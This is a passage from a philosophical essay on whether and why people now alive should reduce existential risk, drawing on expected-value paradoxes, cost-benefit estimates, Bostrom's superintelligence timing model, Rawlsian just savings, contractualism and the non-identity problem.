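Not knowing distant outcomes is a less serious problem for people whose reasons come from what they love or value. Choosing a present for a friend also has effects nobody can imagine, but you aren't trying to find the one with the best effects over all of time. Similarly, a woman who wants humanity to outlive her doesn't need to know whether its whole future will contain more good than bad. This is a difficulty for the argument for setting existential risk aside, which starts from the claim that value depends on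 human valuers. Ignorance of the total consequences is most damaging to people who instead think an impartial total determines what they should do.

### A future with no expected value

Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that the expected value of the future may not exist, even if people could list every possible outcome and its probability. His argument applies to the view that a life counts equally whenever it occurs, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all its lives, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

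The Pasadena game shows how this can happen. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. You gain 2 if that happens on the first toss, lose 2 if it happens on the second, gain 8/3 on the third, lose 4 on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

If you add these gains and losses in order, the total approaches about 0.69. If you add the same terms but take two losses after every gain, the total approaches about 0.35. Other orders can give any total. Nothing in the game determines which order is right, so it has no expected value.

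Nobody is likely to offer humanity this game, but Wilkinson thinks that the distant future might resemble it. Suppose that people spread out into many separate clusters, and that the expansion of the universe eventually carries these so far apart that nothing in one can affect another. No ordinary disaster could then kill everyone. If each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, extremely large totals of life stay fairly probable, and those lives could be good or bad. He simplifies this into what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is:

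a / (b + |v|^1.5), where a and b are positive constants

To find the expected value, one multiplies each v by its probability density and adds up the results. For large v, the product shrinks only about as fast as 1/√v, so the gains and the losses each add up to infinity, and the difference between them is undefined. If there is any chance that this model is right, the future as a whole has no expected value either.

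Our ignorance of distant outcomes also affects everyday choices, so it gives us no special reason to ignore existential risk. If expected value is the only guide, saving a child is no better than doing nothing, and a bowl of Frosties is not even as good as an identical bowl. Wilkinson calls these results absurd and looks for a way to avoid them.

One option is to give extremely good and extremely bad outcomes less than full weight, which can make the sums finite. He prefers to extend expected value theory by ignoring the same small share of the best and worst outcomes, averaging the rest, and finding the value this average approaches as the ignored share shrinks to zero. For the Aquila game that value is zero, which makes sense because the game's gains and losses mirror each other.

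A slightly stronger version of this method can also compare options that change the chance of extinction. If the long future is more likely to be good than bad, any reduction in the risk of extinction is better than any finite benefit to people now. If it is more likely to be bad, the reduction makes things worse, and if the chances are equal, it makes no difference. Wilkinson leans towards thinking the long future is more likely to be good, because future civilisations will probably want their descendants to be happy and have a better than even chance of succeeding.

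This method's verdict depends heavily on whether survival would be good on balance, which is very hard to know. If the estimated chance of a good future rose from 49 to 51 per cent, preventing extinction would change from something to avoid into something more important than any finite present benefit. That seems a good reason not to rely on the method alone. Wilkinson also admits that it might fail under more complicated models of the future. People who share Korsgaard's doubts about adding up benefits across people can avoid the problem altogether.

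### Jonas and the duty of caution

The philosopher Hans Jonas also started from ignorance about the future, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that technology had made human power far greater than human foresight. He thought people could reasonably leave remote effects to chance when they could do little lasting damage, but now that they might destroy the conditions for human life, not knowing what a technology will do is a reason to hold back. Where predictions conflict, he argued, people should give more weight to predictions of bad outcomes.

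Jonas supported this by considering when people may gamble. In his view, a person may bet their own money and sometimes, if necessary, put other people's interests at risk, but nobody may risk humanity's existence in the hope of making life better. He did allow leaders to take a terrible risk to avoid something even worse.

The usual objection to precaution, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it forbids every option and so can't help anyone choose between them. Caution seems to forbid solar geoengineering, which might disrupt the rains that millions of people depend on. But it also seems to forbid doing without geoengineering, since warming might turn out much worse than expected. Research on dangerous viruses raises the same difficulty.

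This is a good objection to a rule that says only "avoid any act that might lead to catastrophe", but Jonas's rule is narrower. Suppose a company wants to release an organism that would make lawns greener, and some biologists have found evidence that it could destroy the world's crops. Keeping the old lawns carries no comparable danger, so people should refuse, even if nobody can quantify the risk. With geoengineering, there may be a catastrophe whether or not people use it, and his rule doesn't settle the choice. People then have to compare the dangers as well as they can, and perhaps begin with small trials that they can stop.

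The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed similar limits in 2006. He would apply strict precaution only when people have no reliable probabilities, would give up little that they care about by playing safe, and face an unacceptable outcome if they don't play safe. The threat also has to be realistic. Without that condition, precaution would forbid both helping an old lady across the road and leaving her at the kerb, since either choice might lead to the birth of someone who ends the world. So Jonas's conclusion doesn't follow from ignorance alone, but also requires some evidence that one option is more dangerous than another.

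Jonas also needed a reason to think that humanity should continue at all. He found it in purposes that he believed exist in nature, whether or not anyone values them. A constructivist can't accept that reason. But if she wants people to exist after her and learns about the biologists' evidence, she has her own reason to keep the organism in the laboratory.

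## What existential risk means for people now alive

An organism that destroyed the world's crops would starve people who are alive today, so someone can want it kept in the laboratory without having any view about the distant future. When a danger is this close, the case for preventing it doesn't have to rest on distant outcomes, contrary to what the last premise of the argument for setting existential risk aside assumes.

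About eight billion people are alive now. If something raises the chance that they will all be killed by one percentage point, the expected number of deaths is:

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 80,000,000

That is roughly the population of Germany. The calculation excludes anyone not yet born, and it holds whether or not value depends on human beings.

Existential risk threatens people now alive, but that doesn't show that people should put it first. The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* distinguishes between thinking that reducing the risk would be good and thinking that doing so deserves priority over other causes. To decide whether it deserves priority, people need to know what the reduction would cost and what else the money could do.

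### What a safer decade is worth

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a rough estimate for someone who sees no value in bringing new happy people into existence. There were then 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so he gave each of them another 32.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose about 247 billion years of life. He assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01 per cent a year, and supposed that spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth. Multiplying these figures gives:

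247 billion years × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 247,000 years of life

Each year of life therefore costs about $4,000. Lewis used ranges instead of single figures for his inputs and got an average of $9,200, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. He concluded that this is a good buy but probably not the best one. The best global health programmes save years of life more cheaply, while extra health spending in rich countries costs more per year saved. A follower of Epicurus would not count the lost years.

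Rich countries already spend a lot to protect their own citizens from small risks. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies the American government's usual cost-benefit method to events that would kill at least five billion people. Most of its risk estimates come from Ord, who puts the chance over the next hundred years at 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent over a decade. An American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

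They propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction as follows:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine, so the programme would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
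- Government agencies value a life saved by looking at how much people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce their own risk of death slightly. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounting it by 7 per cent a year leaves $646 billion.
- About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, whose share is therefore about $517 billion.

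On these figures, the programme would be worth its cost even if only Americans now alive counted. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

The size of the reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has measured it. The estimate comes from imagining a huge number of worlds consistent with what we know, and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, or 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious figures, the benefit to living Americans exceeds the cost only if the reduction is above about 0.08 percentage points, so a slightly lower guess would reverse the result.

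Their case for the pandemic measures is more secure. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another pandemic like it by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so this part of the case doesn't depend on forecasting something that has never happened.

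### Whether the far future changes any decision

If the interests of living people can justify reducing existential risk, it may seem pointless to consider the far future too. Lundgren and Kudlek (2024), in *What we owe (to) the present*, mainly object that strong longtermism would permit, and might even require, harming people alive now for the sake of later generations. But they also claim that longtermists haven't shown that considering the far future changes any practical decision. Tristan D (2024), in *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?*, summarises two of their examples. People could see, without considering the far future, that they should abolish slavery, and they can see that existential risk is urgent by considering only themselves and the next few generations.

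Ord answered in the discussion below the summary that if longtermism and traditional morality recommend the same things, this is no more an objection to one than to the other. He added that followers of traditional morality have almost always neglected existential risk, though their own principles might require them to do much more about it. Lundgren explained in the same discussion that he and Kudlek deny only that people need to think about the far future to know which acts are good, not that people can benefit it.

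This seems right about whether to reduce existential risk, but not about how much to spend on it. Someone who accepts Bostrom's sum would put existential risk first, but on Lewis's figures, someone who counts only the living should fund the best global health programmes first.

Concern for the far future can also affect what people buy. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge for a few thousand people would barely improve the other eight billion's chances of survival, so it is hard to justify on that basis. A longtermist might consider it one of the best things a government could build. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund refuges to the extent that living citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. They expect that most voters would stop supporting a government that went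 further and cut pensions and medical care to make extinction very slightly less likely.

### How likely a catastrophe is

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly supported him. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered the episode in issue 81. Hubinger personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, which amounts to over 800 million expected deaths. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he thought the risk from current models was low but worried about the superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves.

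Some people took this for marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that other prominent figures have given similar estimates for years. The table combines some of these with estimates from Shulman and Thornley, from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

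| Who | Date | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | 2025 | Thermonuclear war | Before 2070 | 11% |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2025 | Engineered pathogen cuts world population by at least a tenth | By 2100 | 7.6% |
| AI researchers (median of 1,321) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI | Not stated | 5% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Listed in 2025 | "Doom" from AI | Not stated | Under 0.01% |
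| Roman Yampolskiy, AI researcher | Listed in 2025 | "Doom" from AI | Not stated | 99.9% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | AI going "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Human extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |

These people are not all estimating the same thing. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future without dying out, and things could go very badly without either happening. An estimate for the next ten years also means something different from one with no end date.

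The average in the researchers' survey was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. The results also depend on who answers. The median was between 40 and 60 per cent when an audience at a public event at Harvard answered a similar question before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI had advanced considerably.

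The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median forecasts moved by more than 69 years when the question was about automating all labour instead of about machines that could do most human jobs.

In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, in the hope that they would agree about existential risks, but they didn't, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well. So their records give no reason to prefer one group's view of extinction to the other's.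 Even if one group had done better, that might not have settled much, because nobody yet knows whether people who forecast the next three years well can also forecast the next eighty.

The same institute surveyed experts and superforecasters again between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050, though such an event need not threaten humanity's survival. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey published in November favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That survey shows that the worry is common among people who know the field, but it does not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

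Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against past cases, as an airline can with its accident rate, because human extinction has never happened and would leave nobody to record it. An estimate of 10 per cent may reflect little more than great uncertainty about a new technology, as Axios says it can inside an AI laboratory. False alarms, the Cuban missile crisis and laboratory leaks provide better evidence about nuclear war and pandemics, but that evidence is still indirect.

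This uncertainty greatly affects Lewis's result. Suppose $1 billion still cuts the year's risk by a hundredth. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent over a decade, the cost of saving a year of life falls from $9,200 to about $92, which might compete with the best global health programmes. If the risk is only 0.01 per cent over a century, the cost rises to about $920,000, and the money would do far more good elsewhere. Someone who counts only living people can therefore set existential risk aside if they have good grounds to think it is tiny. Disagreement among experts makes such confidence hard to justify, although it doesn't show that Hubinger is right.

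### Dangers that come later

The case for reducing existential risk for the sake of people now alive gets weaker as the danger gets further away. Lewis notes that the same reduction in risk ten years from now would do less for people alive today, because some of them will have died by then. Reducing a danger in the year 2200 would do nothing for them.

He mentions a bomb with a timer set for a thousand years. It would harm no one now alive, but planting it would still be wrong on many person-affecting views. On these views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist, and the bomb's victims will exist. But objecting on their behalf requires giving weight to people who haven't been born, which the earlier calculation avoided by counting only the eight billion people now alive.

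### Risking extinction for a longer life

Living people may also want to risk humanity's survival because they stand to gain from doing so. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when launching an AI far more capable than any human would be best for people who already exist. He leaves out the future generations that his earlier calculation depended on.

Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if:

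(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The limit is that high mostly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

A launch might be safer after more research, but people would die while they waited. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year. If p is the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is:

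t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 1.7 years |
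| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting often lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if research makes little progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is fast. In the middle column, people who wait should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, which still means 1.5 billion expected deaths.

The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, and so an average of 40 years left to live. But about 0.8 per cent of the world's population actually dies each year, or 170,000 people a day, because most people are not yet old. More realistic death rates would favour longer waits.

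Bostrom argues that people should usually wait longer to launch if they care less about later years of life, or value each extra year less the more they already have, and should wait less if life after the launch would be much better than life now. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, so they should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

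In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the support for faster AI development in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic objected in an online discussion of the paper that its calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem, and that people would quote it in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered, but that the stance could be one part of a more plausible view.

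The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to risk his own life, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who would rather have their 40 years. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had already found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

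Living people also care about more than their own life expectancy. Bostrom accepts that a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but expects such wishes to be roughly balanced by those of young people who want their grandparents to live. He also notes that people may care about generations not yet born, which his models leave out. On a Humean view, a woman who wants humanity to outlive her could coherently refuse a gamble that would raise her own life expectancy, while a neighbour without that wish could accept it.

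## What the living owe to people who will exist

Someone who doesn't care whether humanity outlives her might still owe something to the people who would have to live with the consequences of taking risks with its future.

People would still exist after many existential catastrophes. Augustine Akah, in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), describes the four kinds that Bostrom distinguishes. In a "bang", a sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life on earth. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into something more. A "shriek" or a "whimper" leaves an advanced civilisation that in the end achieves little or nothing of what people value. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also discuss the fear that AI surveillance and longer lifespans could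 let a dictator stay in power for a very long time.

Someone born under that dictatorship in 2400 could fairly ask why people in our century let it happen. As Schmidt and Barrett point out, future people can't take part in our politics or markets. The living have to work out for themselves what her complaint would be and how much it should count.

### A rule for every generation

Rawls worked on a milder version of this problem, which was how much each generation should save for the next. The people in his thought experiment know they are all contemporaries, but behind the veil of ignorance they don't know which generation they belong to or how rich their society is. He refused to imagine a meeting of everyone who will ever live, because he thought it would stretch fantasy too far. Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, gives a better reason. How much people save affects who is born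 later, so some of those at the meeting would be deciding whether they themselves would ever exist.

People of the same generation who want as much as possible for themselves seem to have no reason to save anything for later generations. They can't change whether earlier generations saved, and either way they will be better off if they spend what they have.

In 1971 Rawls avoided this result by assuming that each party represents a family line and cares about its descendants. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) recounts the philosopher Jane English's objection that this assumption builds the answer into the premises. The assumption also makes the duty depend on affection, and even people who love their grandchildren rarely feel much for descendants ten generations away.

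Rawls later dropped the assumption that the parties care about their descendants. Under his revised rule, which English had also proposed, the parties care only about themselves but must choose a savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Someone who would object if her ancestors had used everything up must therefore accept the same limit on her own consumption, whether or not she cares about anyone who comes after her.

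Mogensen uses evidential decision theory to explain why the parties should be guided by what they would have wanted their ancestors to do, even though they can't influence those ancestors. The theory tells people to choose the option they would most like to learn they will choose. Every generation is supposed to follow the same principle, so if the parties choose to save, they gain welcome evidence that their ancestors saved too. Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice can bring about, would still tell them to save nothing.

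The principle Rawls expected the parties to choose is quite mild. A society saves a little while it is poor and more as it grows richer, until it has secured just institutions. After that, people need only maintain those institutions and the wealth that supports them. Ramsey's rule required far more saving, and Mogensen cites a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which people should save at least two thirds of what they produce.

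There is a difficulty about the first generation, which saves without having inherited any savings. Picchio illustrates it with made-up levels of income:

| Principle | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody saves | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's principle | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

If the parties follow maximin, the rule of making the worst possible position as good as it can be, they will choose not to save, because 2 is better than 1. Picchio argues that they should instead aim for the best possible position, since they could gain a lot and would lose only a little if they came first. But he concludes that they would then prefer a principle requiring continued economic growth, which Rawls wanted to avoid.

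Existential risk changes this calculation. Suppose a generation could make itself slightly richer by taking a gamble that might leave everyone after it under a permanent tyranny. The people living under the tyranny would then be the worst off, rather than a first generation that forgoes some income. Rawls thought maximin was reasonable when people can't estimate the probabilities, have little to gain above what the cautious choice guarantees, and might end up with something they could hardly accept. All three conditions seem to hold here. The parties would want earlier generations to have refused the gamble, so they would have to refuse it too.

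The reasoning is less secure when the possible gain is huge, as with Bostrom's 1,400 years of life. Rawls suggested that the third condition might be enough by itself, but a person who stood to gain that much might not agree. But the argument does not depend on how many people will live in the future, so a constructivist can reject Bostrom's sum and still accept a rule against gambling with the institutions that later people will need.

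### Pensions, waste and constitutions

Rawls's parties are imaginary, and someone might refuse to be bound by what they would choose. Onora O'Neill starts instead from what people already assume when they act (Besch, 2004, *On Practical Constructivism and Reasonableness*). When we act on other people, we assume that they are separate from us and can act for themselves (plurality), that at least one side can affect the other (connection), and that their powers are limited, so what we do can hurt them (finitude). In her view, nobody can coherently rely on these assumptions for practical purposes and then drop them "when ethical questions arise".

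The argument does not require influence to run both ways, so it can include people who will never be able to affect us. It also covers much of ordinary public life. A state that pays today's pensioners out of today's contributions promises a worker of 25 that people not yet born will contribute when she is 80, which assumes that they will work, earn and obey the law. Experts advising on the American nuclear waste repository in New Mexico designed warnings meant to last for 10,000 years. Such warnings make sense only if there may be people who could dig there, understand the warnings and die of radiation. People who write a constitution expect later judges and citizens to interpret it, and governments that borrow for fifty years expect later taxpayers to repay the debt.

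On O'Neill's argument, a government that relies on later people in these ways can't then deny that they have moral standing. In *Setting the scope of climate justice*, Luzzatto (2021) makes a similar argument about climate change, claiming that actions which presuppose the agency of future people create duties of justice to them. Luzzatto applies this mainly to collective agents such as states, which seems sensible because a state with a nuclear industry can hardly avoid assuming something about the year 2400, though one person might.

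Besch thinks O'Neill's argument is circular. A torturer knows that his victim can act and suffer, and uses this knowledge to hurt him more, without contradicting himself about the facts. To show that the torturer must give his victim moral standing, O'Neill needs a further premise that vulnerable beings who can act deserve it, which is close to what she was trying to prove.

O'Neill starts from the moral standing that people already give to some of their contemporaries. She argues that if they give it because those contemporaries can act and suffer, they should extend it to everyone who can. Besch replies that O'Neill hasn't shown that this is their reason. They might have another, such as shared citizenship.

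This is a good objection if the argument is meant to convince a torturer. It is less help to a finance minister who agrees that a stranger in another country matters morally, borrows money that taxpayers in 2080 will have to repay, and says that those taxpayers don't matter. The minister has to name something that the stranger has and the taxpayers will lack. The date alone is a poor candidate, because the minister is already relying on people who will live then to repay the debt.

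Besch also points out that "moral standing" could mean only that a person's good matters, or that we must be able to justify our principles to that person. Even the weaker meaning is enough to reject the claim that distant people give the living no reason to act.

### How people not yet born can object

Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's account of right and wrong, gives future people the stronger kind of standing. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. In *What We Owe to Future People*, Finneron-Burns (2015) applies the theory to future generations and quotes Scanlon's remark that we have reason to be able to justify our actions even to people who "are not yet born".

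Contractualists ask what reasons anyone in a certain position would have to reject a principle. They don't poll the living about this, so they don't need to hear from future people either. Scanlon calls these generic reasons, and they include wanting to avoid injury, to keep some privacy and to have friends. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, calls such a position a standpoint. A driver deciding whether to go fast through a village doesn't need to know who lives there or what they are like. It is enough to know that someone may be crossing the road and that people in that position don't want to be hit.

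Future people can have standpoints in the same way. Finneron-Burns thinks they don't need a trustee, because trustees are for creatures that can't assess reasons, and future people just don't exist yet. In one of her examples, a rule to cut pollution would require Carol to buy a slightly more expensive car. If everyone may drive whatever they like, Fred, who will live much later, will have worse health and less secure food. Carol has a reason to object to the rule, but Fred has a much stronger reason to object to having no rule, so his objection outweighs hers.

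Living people can also have the stronger objection. They might reasonably reject a principle that required them to give up a decent life to conserve resources. The size of the risk also matters, because contractualists compare people's objections one at a time and don't add them up. Kumar weighs an objection to a risky activity by how bad the harm would be for a person in that position and how likely it is. Bostrom's reduction in risk was one part in a hundred million. A person in 2400 has only a very weak objection to someone's failure to reduce her risk by that amount, and it doesn't become stronger because trillions of others could make the same objection. Contractualism therefore supports strong duties to avoid serious risks of tyranny or collapse, but not giving everything up for tiny reductions in risk.

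Kumar thinks it matters whether we owe these duties to someone or simply have them, because people usually give priority to what they owe one another. If protecting the future were only a general good cause, a government could put today's jobs first because it owes something to today's workers. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, takes a middle view, on which people in the distant future already have a moral status as "expected persons", and so already have some rights, but less stringent ones.

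### The risky policy

All this assumes that a present choice can wrong a later person. Derek Parfit described a case that makes this hard to believe. A community chooses between two energy policies. One is safe, while the other gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for the next century but buries nuclear waste where an earthquake might one day release it. The community chooses the risky policy, and many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about age 40. They have no symptoms until then, and their lives are well worth living.

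Suppose one of them is called Ana. The policy changed where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. After centuries of such changes, hardly anyone alive would have existed under the safe policy. Ana would not have lived to 80 if the community had chosen that policy, because she would never have been born.

The argument that nobody did anything wrong goes like this:

1. An act harms a person only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
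2. The risky policy didn't make Ana worse off, because otherwise she would not have existed, and her life is worth living.
3. An act that harms nobody isn't wrong.
4. The same is true of all the other victims, so choosing the policy wasn't wrong.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, and the difficulty of saying where the argument fails is called the non-identity problem. If burying drums of toxic waste affects who will exist to drink the water when they leak, it is less obvious that the burial makes those people worse off. The problem also applies to Rawls's revised rule. Mogensen observes that the parties might want earlier generations to have saved exactly as much as they did, because otherwise the parties would almost certainly not exist. The rule would then count any history as just.

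Kumar rejects the third step. A reckless driver who speeds past a child learning to ride a bicycle wrongs her even if he misses, whether or not he harms her, because he exposes her to a risk without good reason.

But the child existed when the driver went past, and Ana didn't exist when the community chose its policy. Kumar replies that statements about risk depend on the evidence available at the time and on the kind of person concerned, and are never about a particular person in all her detail. He imagines a couple whose doctor tells them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a risk of severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Kumar says they put their child at risk and were lucky, even if her genes now show that she in particular was never going to have the defects.

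So the community has to consider anyone who will live near the waste centuries later. Such a person has a strong reason not to want to die at 40. People in the next century have a much weaker reason to want a slightly higher standard of living, and they have a safe alternative. Anyone living near the waste later could therefore reasonably reject a principle that permits the risky policy. Ana turns out to be one of those people, so the community wronged her.

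Parfit anticipated a further reply. If someone told him his mother had violated his rights by conceiving him with a condition that would shorten his life, he would waive those rights because he was glad to be alive. Ana might say the same. Kumar agrees that she can't wholly regret the policy, but thinks she can still blame the people who chose it. This is plausible, since a man whose parents met in a prison camp can be glad he exists and still condemn whoever built the camp. The community also showed little regard for whoever would live near the waste, and Ana's later gratitude for being alive doesn't change that.

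Kumar's answer depends on the assumption that the reasons belonging to a standpoint don't include an interest in existing. If they did, Ana's strongest reason would favour the policy, since she wouldn't exist without it. A contractualist can reply that nobody is waiting to exist, so nobody needs a principle that would bring them into existence. But Ana does exist, and she may ask why her objection should ignore the most important thing the policy did for her. The philosopher David Boonin has argued that a solution to the non-identity problem shouldn't be harder to believe than the problem itself. Kumar says his solution passes this test because it uses only the ordinary contractualist account of risk. Some readers will still find it strange that an act can wrong a person who has no reason to wish it undone.

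If nobody ends up near the waste, Kumar says, then choosing the policy was wrong but wronged no one. That result is odd, though tolerable for an energy policy.

### People who can't pay us back

Followers of Thomas Hobbes would object to all this from the start. They see moral rules as terms that self-interested people accept because each of them does better if everyone complies. People in 2400 can't offer us anything or threaten us, so we have no bargain with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that this lack of direct reciprocity can make it seem that justice doesn't apply between people who are never alive together. Rawls had the same worry: "We can do something for posterity but it can do nothing for us."

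One reply is that each generation receives knowledge, buildings and laws from the one before and passes them on to the next. The philosopher David Gauthier, who defended a Hobbesian theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), pointed out that generations also overlap. The old need the young to look after them and pay their pensions, and the young will later need people who are younger still, so cooperation can continue indefinitely without anybody bargaining with the unborn.

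A chain of bargains between overlapping generations works well for schools and pensions but badly for buried waste that stays safe for three centuries. Every generation that overlaps with ours could accept the waste without losing anything, and the people it eventually kills could not bargain with those who buried it. Protecting them requires a rule that each generation hand on something at least as good as it received, counting hidden dangers as well as assets. That rule is fair, but it requires more than self-interested people would agree to. Rawls accepted this when he described reciprocity as lying between altruism and mutual advantage.

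The first generation in such a chain can fairly complain that it gives without having received. Nobody alive today can make that complaint, because we inherited vaccines, railways and the rule of law from people who got nothing from us.

Scanlon rejects the Hobbesian premise that morality is a bargain for mutual benefit. Finneron-Burns explains why with the example of a homeless man with severe physical disabilities, who can neither harm nor benefit me. On the Hobbesian view, I would owe him nothing. A consistent Hobbesian may accept that, but then the objection is not specific to future people, since it also excludes powerless people alive now. Brandstedt (2015), in *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*, is more willing to agree with Hume and Rawls that justice depends on people's circumstances, but argues from a constructivist position that justice between generations can still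 make sense.

### What governments have declared

On 22 September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, attached to a longer agreement called the Pact for the Future. Governments pledged in the declaration to safeguard the needs and interests of people who don't yet exist. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a similar declaration in 1997 that included an article on the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind. Neither declaration is legally binding.

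To a realist, governments' declarations about future generations can at most recognise a duty that already existed. They matter more to someone like Lenman, who builds morality from shared standards. A declaration adopted by governments with very different religions and political systems is some evidence, though fairly weak, that concern for later people could be one of those standards. Diplomats will agree to a great deal that requires nothing of their governments, and a government can declare things that few of its citizens care about.

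Critics can also hold a government to its declarations. If a government declares that it will safeguard future generations but sees no reason at all to reduce the risk of a permanent tyranny, then, like Joe with his last train, it either didn't mean what it said or is being inconsistent. It could become consistent by repudiating the declaration. A Humean would then have to look at what else its citizens value, while a contractualist would say that the government still owed later people a justification.

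## Whether extinction wrongs anyone

When the radiation reaches Ana, she can at least blame the people who chose the risky policy. Extinction would leave nobody in her position. Suppose a scientist releases a virus that makes everyone permanently infertile and has no other effect on the body. Everybody now alive can still live a full lifespan, and the last of them dies a little over a century later. Trillions of people who might have lived never will, but it is hard to say that the scientist has wronged people who never exist.

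Person-affecting views run into the same difficulty, because people who never exist aren't there for the outcome to be worse for.

### The complaints of the living

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible reasons against extinction:

1. Millions of people would never be born.
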